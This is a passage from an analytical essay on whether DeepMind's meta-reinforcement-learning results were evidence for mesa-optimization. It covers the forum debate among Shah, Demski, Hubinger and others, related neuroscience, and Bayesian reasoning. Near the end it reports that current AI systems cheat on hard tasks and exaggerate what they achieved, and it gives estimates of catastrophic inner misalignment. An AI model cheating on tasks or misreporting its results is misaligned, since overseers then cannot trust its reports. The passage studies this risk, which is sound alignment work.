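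These rats were earning more food because they had learned that getting a reward in a patch meant less food to come there. An observer who knew only that rewards normally strengthen the actions before them might think the rats were defying their training. This is the reverse of Demski's point about misalignment that looks functional, because here an inner learner can seem to reject a reward while pursuing reward more effectively.

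Sun and colleagues did not examine changes in connections, so they can't say what produced the new patterns. They describe meta-learning as reshaping activity patterns that the prefrontal cortex already had. That fits Byrnes's picture, in which experience adjusts a built-in learner, at least as well as it fits the idea that reward builds a learner from nothing. But the rats had already spent one or two weeks learning the simpler version of the task, so the recordings can't show where the original patterns came from.

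Theorists are still developing the 2018 idea. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-RL to explain the anterior cingulate cortex, a region whose role researchers still dispute. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends DeepMind's model to a network that learns which calculations are worth the resources they use, and the network reproduces activity recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that prefrontal circuits could plan by using separate groups of neurons to represent different moments in the future.

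The planning theory is the most relevant to Scholl's argument, because a prefrontal cortex that plans would meet the search requirement that DeepMind's small network probably didn't. Planning alone wouldn't show whether the plans serve a goal that dopamine wouldn't reward. Experimenters could look for such a goal by letting animals learn that entering a certain place changes what they later work for, as an addictive drug might, and seeing whether they avoid the place. The place would need to have no other unpleasant effects, since animals could learn to avoid those through ordinary reinforcement.

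## Should the result have changed anyone's mind about mesa-optimization?

Most of the animal experiments came after August 2020, so readers of Scholl's post had to judge the DeepMind result without them. Many treated the result as strong evidence that training often produces mesa-optimizers. Shah thought it should hardly have changed anyone's mind, whichever of two meanings they gave "mesa-optimizer."

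### Shah's dilemma

People might use the "likelihood" of mesa-optimization to mean the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. Shah considered the result "~zero evidence" for that, because a network can play well with or without searching. The researchers also recorded the activity of the network's units, so Shah wasn't quite right to say that the paper covered only the behavior of a good policy. But those recordings show what the network kept track of, not whether it compared options.

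People might instead mean the chance that a trained policy will learn without changing its weights. Shah thought this was true almost by definition for any intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning. In this sense, the probability is already about 1, so no experiment can raise it much.

Shah had originally read the 2019 paper in this broader way, taking internal search as a concrete example of learning in general. Other people meant various things by "search", and most of them thought nobody could tell from a network's behavior in training whether it was a mesa-optimizer.

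The argument about intelligent systems doesn't cover DeepMind's network, which had 48 memory units and was nowhere near generally intelligent. Its learning within an episode therefore doesn't follow from any definition. To claim that readers should have expected that learning too, Shah needs the separate argument that good play on bandits requires tracking rewards and that training usually produces good play.

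Shah also pointed out that, on the broad meaning, the chance of getting mesa-optimizers from reinforcement learning is the same as the chance of getting general intelligence from it. That chance isn't fixed by definition, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts of AI progress, thought the result bore on it. He saw support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing methods will produce very capable systems once the networks are big enough. If a simple network could find a more efficient way of learning by itself, perhaps researchers didn't need any further insights. This was a reasonable conclusion, at least for someone who hadn't followed the field since 2016. But it concerns how fast AI might progress, not whether the resulting systems would have the wrong goals.

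### Meanings in between

Shah had elsewhere described a case between the two meanings. A network might behave badly in new situations in a way that makes it sensible to say it has the wrong goal, whether or not it contains a search algorithm. Shah wanted people to worry about this case, but thought most readers of the 2019 paper worried about explicit search instead.

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote that paper, agreed. Mikulik also led the later comparison of trained networks with optimal players and argued with Hubinger in the comments about why activations do the learning. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik admitted usually using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle case, though "strictly that's sinful" because the paper ties the term to search. Answering a question from Mikulik, Hubinger insisted that the term requires search, and thought that humans probably count as mesa-optimizers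 but aren't central examples. Two of the people who introduced the term used it differently, so it isn't surprising that readers of Scholl's post did too.

A simple game illustrates the middle case. An agent earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. If keys are scarce in training, going to the nearest key is an excellent rule, and a small network can learn it without any search. In a world with many keys and few chests, the same network will still be good at collecting keys, but it will go on collecting ones it can't use, even though its trainers wanted it to open chests.

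An experiment could provide evidence about this kind of failure, so Shah's dilemma doesn't apply to the middle meaning. But DeepMind's experiments weren't designed to detect such failures. The networks earned close to the best possible reward on many of their tasks, which gives no sign of a goal other than reward. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones, but they were drawing wrong conclusions from the evidence rather than skillfully pursuing another goal.

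Vaniver offered another definition in a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. Mesa-optimization happens when training, which searches through many possible networks, finds one that itself searches through a different set of options. Vaniver thought some of these inner searches were probably harmless, such as a bandit player updating its estimates, and wasn't sure "search" was the right word for that. The dangerous ones would break a restriction that people had placed on the training procedure and assumed would hold for everything it produced.

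The bandit networks do break one such restriction. An engineer might set a very low learning rate so that no single reward can change the agent's behavior much. This limits the outer algorithm, but a well-trained network playing the linked game will still switch arms after one failed press. An engineer who thought the agent's behavior would stay fixed once its weights were frozen would have learned something useful from the DeepMind result. They could have learned the same thing from Shah's theory, though, and it concerns the agent's memory rather than its goals.

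Scholl's own argument was based more on the brain than on DeepMind's networks. If the 2018 theory is right and the prefrontal cortex performs search, future meta-RL systems might also develop a learner that searches, even if DeepMind's hadn't.

This also avoids the dilemma, because the evidence comes from neuroscience rather than from how well a network plays bandits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2018 paper raises a reader's confidence in the theory from 20 to 50 percent. The reader is 80 percent sure that the prefrontal cortex searches and, if it does, 50 percent sure that dopamine-driven learning, rather than genes, built the search. The chance that all three are true then rises from 8 to 20 percent. That's a meaningful increase, but it depends on a theory the paper supported only with simulations, and later mouse experiments have challenged part of that theory. The reader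 would also have to generalize from a single example, the brain, to artificial networks with a very different history.

### How one result can affect two readers differently

We can use Bayes' rule to see why intelligent readers disagreed about the strength of the evidence. Take the claim that networks trained this way usually search internally. Let p be the probability of seeing the DeepMind result if the claim is true, and q the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A reader's belief in the claim should then become

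(prior × p) / (prior × p + (1 − prior) × q),

where the prior is the reader's belief beforehand.

Suppose two readers both start out giving mesa-optimization a 20 percent chance. One finds it hard to see how a network could keep learning with frozen weights unless it contained something sophisticated, and the other knows that a network can do this just by keeping a running count.

| | Reader who is surprised | Reader who knows the theory |
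|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the result if networks usually search | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Chance of the result if they usually don't | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Belief after | 43% | 20% |

The surprised reader calculates 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 42.9 percent. The other calculates 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.784), or 20.2 percent. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the surprised reader gave a network without search a 0.3 chance of succeeding, which is far too low. After learning about the running count, that reader should raise the 0.3 to something like 0.98, which brings the belief back to about 20 percent.

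People often have the knowledge they need to judge a piece of evidence but don't think to use it. Kokotajlo went through something like this. After reading Shah's comment, Kokotajlo added a note to the original reaction, suggesting that the result was evidence only for people who hadn't understood the theory well enough to predict it, perhaps including Kokotajlo. The note also says that Kokotajlo would probably have predicted it correctly if asked.

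Suppose a reader gives each column of the table a 50 percent chance of being right. The result raises this reader's belief in search from 20 to 27 percent. It also raises their belief in the theory from 50 to 70 percent, because the result was more likely if the theory was right. So even a reader who had never heard the theory should have learned more about it than about search.

Shah's summary of the argument goes from "you shouldn't be surprised" to "you shouldn't be updating". This step works if the reader was already nearly certain of the result, because the result can raise a belief to at most its prior probability divided by the probability the reader gave the result. If the reader was 98 percent sure that the network would succeed, a 20 percent belief can rise to at most 20.4 percent. If the reader was only 70 percent sure, it could rise to 29 percent.

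Pongo's objection that reinforcement learning often fails to find good policies is a reason to be less sure, but it doesn't help Scholl much. If training fails 30 percent of the time whether or not networks tend to search, then p and q are both 0.7 and the belief stays at 20 percent. The result supports search only if searching networks are more likely to succeed on these particular tasks, and there's little reason to think they are, because the tasks were so small.

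### Where each person ended up

Participants in the discussion disagreed about what DeepMind's findings implied, but nobody disputed the findings themselves. One reader had reproduced the two-step and Harlow experiments.

Scholl kept the original interpretation. Shah still objected to people changing their views so strongly because of the result, but accepted the researchers' surprise as evidence against the claim that the result would be obvious to people in reinforcement learning.

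Kokotajlo became less sure that the result was important. Hubinger had seen nothing new in it from the start.

Demski's position changed the most. An edit to "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control" replaced "significant evidence" with only a small amount. Demski admitted not having read the DeepMind paper to see exactly what the researchers did, and said that something as unimpressive as bandit problems should have been expected. (Shah had only skimmed the paper too, and described it as a study of bandits, though it also included the Harlow and two-step experiments.)

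But Demski still expected inner alignment problems to be more common than before. As systems grew, they had been moving from just doing a task toward learning how to learn. Demski considered this riskier and saw no reason for the trend to stop. Shah found this reasonable and couldn't see how else one could think about it. Demski replied, "previously, I thought of it as a black swan event", meaning something rare and hard to foresee.

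Demski's change of mind seems legitimate, because people, unlike an ideal reasoner, haven't already drawn every conclusion from what they know and can have reason to change their minds just by thinking. But it doesn't give anyone else a reason to treat the DeepMind result as evidence, since Demski could have reached the same view by thinking about GPT-3.

Demski also continued to move away from Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. Demski listed this among the essay's contentious claims.

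### The dispute over the forum's standards

Scholl's post had reached 58 karma (net votes) on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for alignment researchers. According to Shah, this was the highest of any post there up to then. The moderators had curated it, and Demski had written a follow-up. All this happened within a week, before anyone had prominently raised Shah's objection.

Shah called this a failure of the community, not of Scholl, and was sorry to see people begin to downvote the post. Shah suggested three possible explanations:

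- Readers didn't know reinforcement learning.
- They upvoted anything that supported their side.
- They believed whatever a post said without checking it.

Shah wrote that any of these would be "a pretty damning critique of the forum". When Scholl asked about this, Shah said the most likely cause was that many readers hadn't checked the details, and those who had didn't know enough to see that the result was expected.

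Vaniver didn't see a problem, since even many machine learning experts don't know the theory. He thought writers should explain things at a more basic level. Shah was happy with basic explanations, but objected that readers had treated a predictable result as important evidence. He said a good explanation of the result wouldn't excuse that.

Hubinger's behavior helps explain what went wrong. Before Shah commented, Hubinger had told another forum member, Adam Shimi, that the post contained nothing new and wasn't evidence about the internal structure of networks. Hubinger upvoted it anyway, to encourage people on the forum to engage with academic research, but didn't comment because Hubinger had limited time and didn't want to repeat the relevant points from earlier work.

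That was a sensible decision for one busy person, but the moderator who curated the post took the silence as a sign that experts accepted it. The moderator later explained that they had relied mostly on two colleagues' judgment, partly because there didn't seem to be much disagreement. In fact, one of the most relevant experts had privately rejected the post's main conclusion and had also upvoted it. The moderator afterwards withdrew the endorsement, but hadn't checked Shah's argument either, and ended up agnostic about the post's importance. One suggestion was to give readers more ways to react than a single vote, so that they could welcome a post without seeming to agree with it.

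Another worry was that Shah's criticism would discourage people from posting. One commenter thought it was valuable to hear when researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI described something that sounded like mesa-optimization, even if the forum should be much more skeptical of such reports. The reply was that some discouragement is good, because people should push back against claims that are wrong or too confident.

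Both sides have a point, and the two points are compatible. Scholl's notes introduced people to a relevant result and prompted a better explanation than the interview had given. The harm came from readers reacting too strongly. Shah apologized for sounding confrontational, and the criticism persuaded the people who engaged with it. Within days, Kokotajlo and Demski had both revised what they had written. Readers who saw the curated post and never returned would have missed the criticism.

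The lack of knowledge was hard to fix. When a reader asked Shah to recommend something for learning reinforcement learning, Shah had no good recommendation and suggested asking people who had taught themselves from textbooks, such as Alex Turner. Turner had found the textbooks very boring, very old or very superficial. The reader thought that even a tentative suggestion from Shah would help. Shah disagreed. Shah had found that caveats get lost as advice spreads, and could imagine someone spending two months on a book because "Rohin recommended it".

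### Would the problems show early enough to fix?

Demski now expected inner alignment problems to be common, so Shah asked whether Demski also now thought they would appear in real systems well before those systems were powerful enough to take over the world. Shah considered this a key reason for optimism, and expected many people at MIRI to disagree.

Another commenter doubted that they would. Yudkowsky, for example, seemed to expect people to see the problems and try unsuccessfully to patch them. Shah agreed that the real disagreement might come later. People who see a problem may not understand its cause, and people who understand the cause may hide the symptoms instead of fixing it or holding off on building the system.

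The two then exchanged rough probabilities, which both said they were making up. Shah's apply only to cases where one AI system based on neural networks fails to do what one person wants.

| Question | The other commenter | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers fix the problems within about 40 years? | About 85% that the problems are extremely hard and effectively can't be solved in that time | About 90% that there are no such problems or that researchers could fix them |
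| Will developers use the fixes? | If fixes are cheap and easy, about 90% for large organizations and 50% for small ones, but only about a 10% chance that fixes will be cheap enough | Less than 10% that a team causes a catastrophe by not using a fix that exists |
| How much risk comes from one small company that doesn't use them? | No figure, but fixes will probably need to be used very reliably | Less than 10%, and probably less than 1% on reflection |

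Shah's 90 percent includes the possibility that the problems never arise, so the two answers about 40 years aren't exact opposites. Suppose Shah had accepted the commenter's figures and given researchers only a 15 percent chance of fixing the problems if they arose. To reach 90 percent overall, Shah would have had to put the chance of their arising at only about 12 percent. More likely, the two disagreed about how hard the problems would be to fix. The DeepMind result can't settle that, since the networks showed no misaligned goal to correct.

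The commenter hoped to discuss these points with someone from MIRI. In late 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky did hold a written discussion about alignment, with comments from Ngo and several others. It was the last in a series of conversations organized around MIRI's views.

There is now some evidence from working systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that cheat on very hard tasks and exaggerate what they have achieved. Runs that cheat accomplish less but look better, and AI reviewers often miss the cheating unless they are told what to look for. The essay doesn't report direct, obviously intentional lies, at least from Anthropic's systems. So a kind of misalignment has appeared early, as Shah expected, and it doesn't require an internal search. But a developer could easily make it worse by rewarding work for looking good, which is the kind of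 superficial fix the pessimists feared.

One forum member cited Shah's view that training probably won't produce search, because training favors efficiency and search takes more computation than simple rules. A later reader found this ironic, because OpenAI's o-series models seemed to rely on search both in training and in use. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, and can try several approaches along the way. But a search written out in text differs from one hidden in a model's activations, because people can at least try to read the text.

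In the later essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalls three reasons, from a talk in early 2024, to think that inner alignment could be a serious problem. Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that simply scaling up pretrained models, such as text predictors, would lead to catastrophic misalignment, and a 10 to 15 percent chance that reinforcement learning on top of such models would accidentally select a misaligned character. The highest figure, 20 to 25 percent, was for large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. One reader replied that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for such traits, so turning a benign model into a dangerous one would probably take more of it than developers will ever use.

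All three reasons concern how developers train a system, not whether it contains a search algorithm. On the highest of them, Hubinger thought the most important factor was whether the training tasks last long enough to reward the wrong kind of behavior. In DeepMind's bandit experiments, an episode ended after a hundred presses, and nothing the network did in one episode could affect its rewards in the next.
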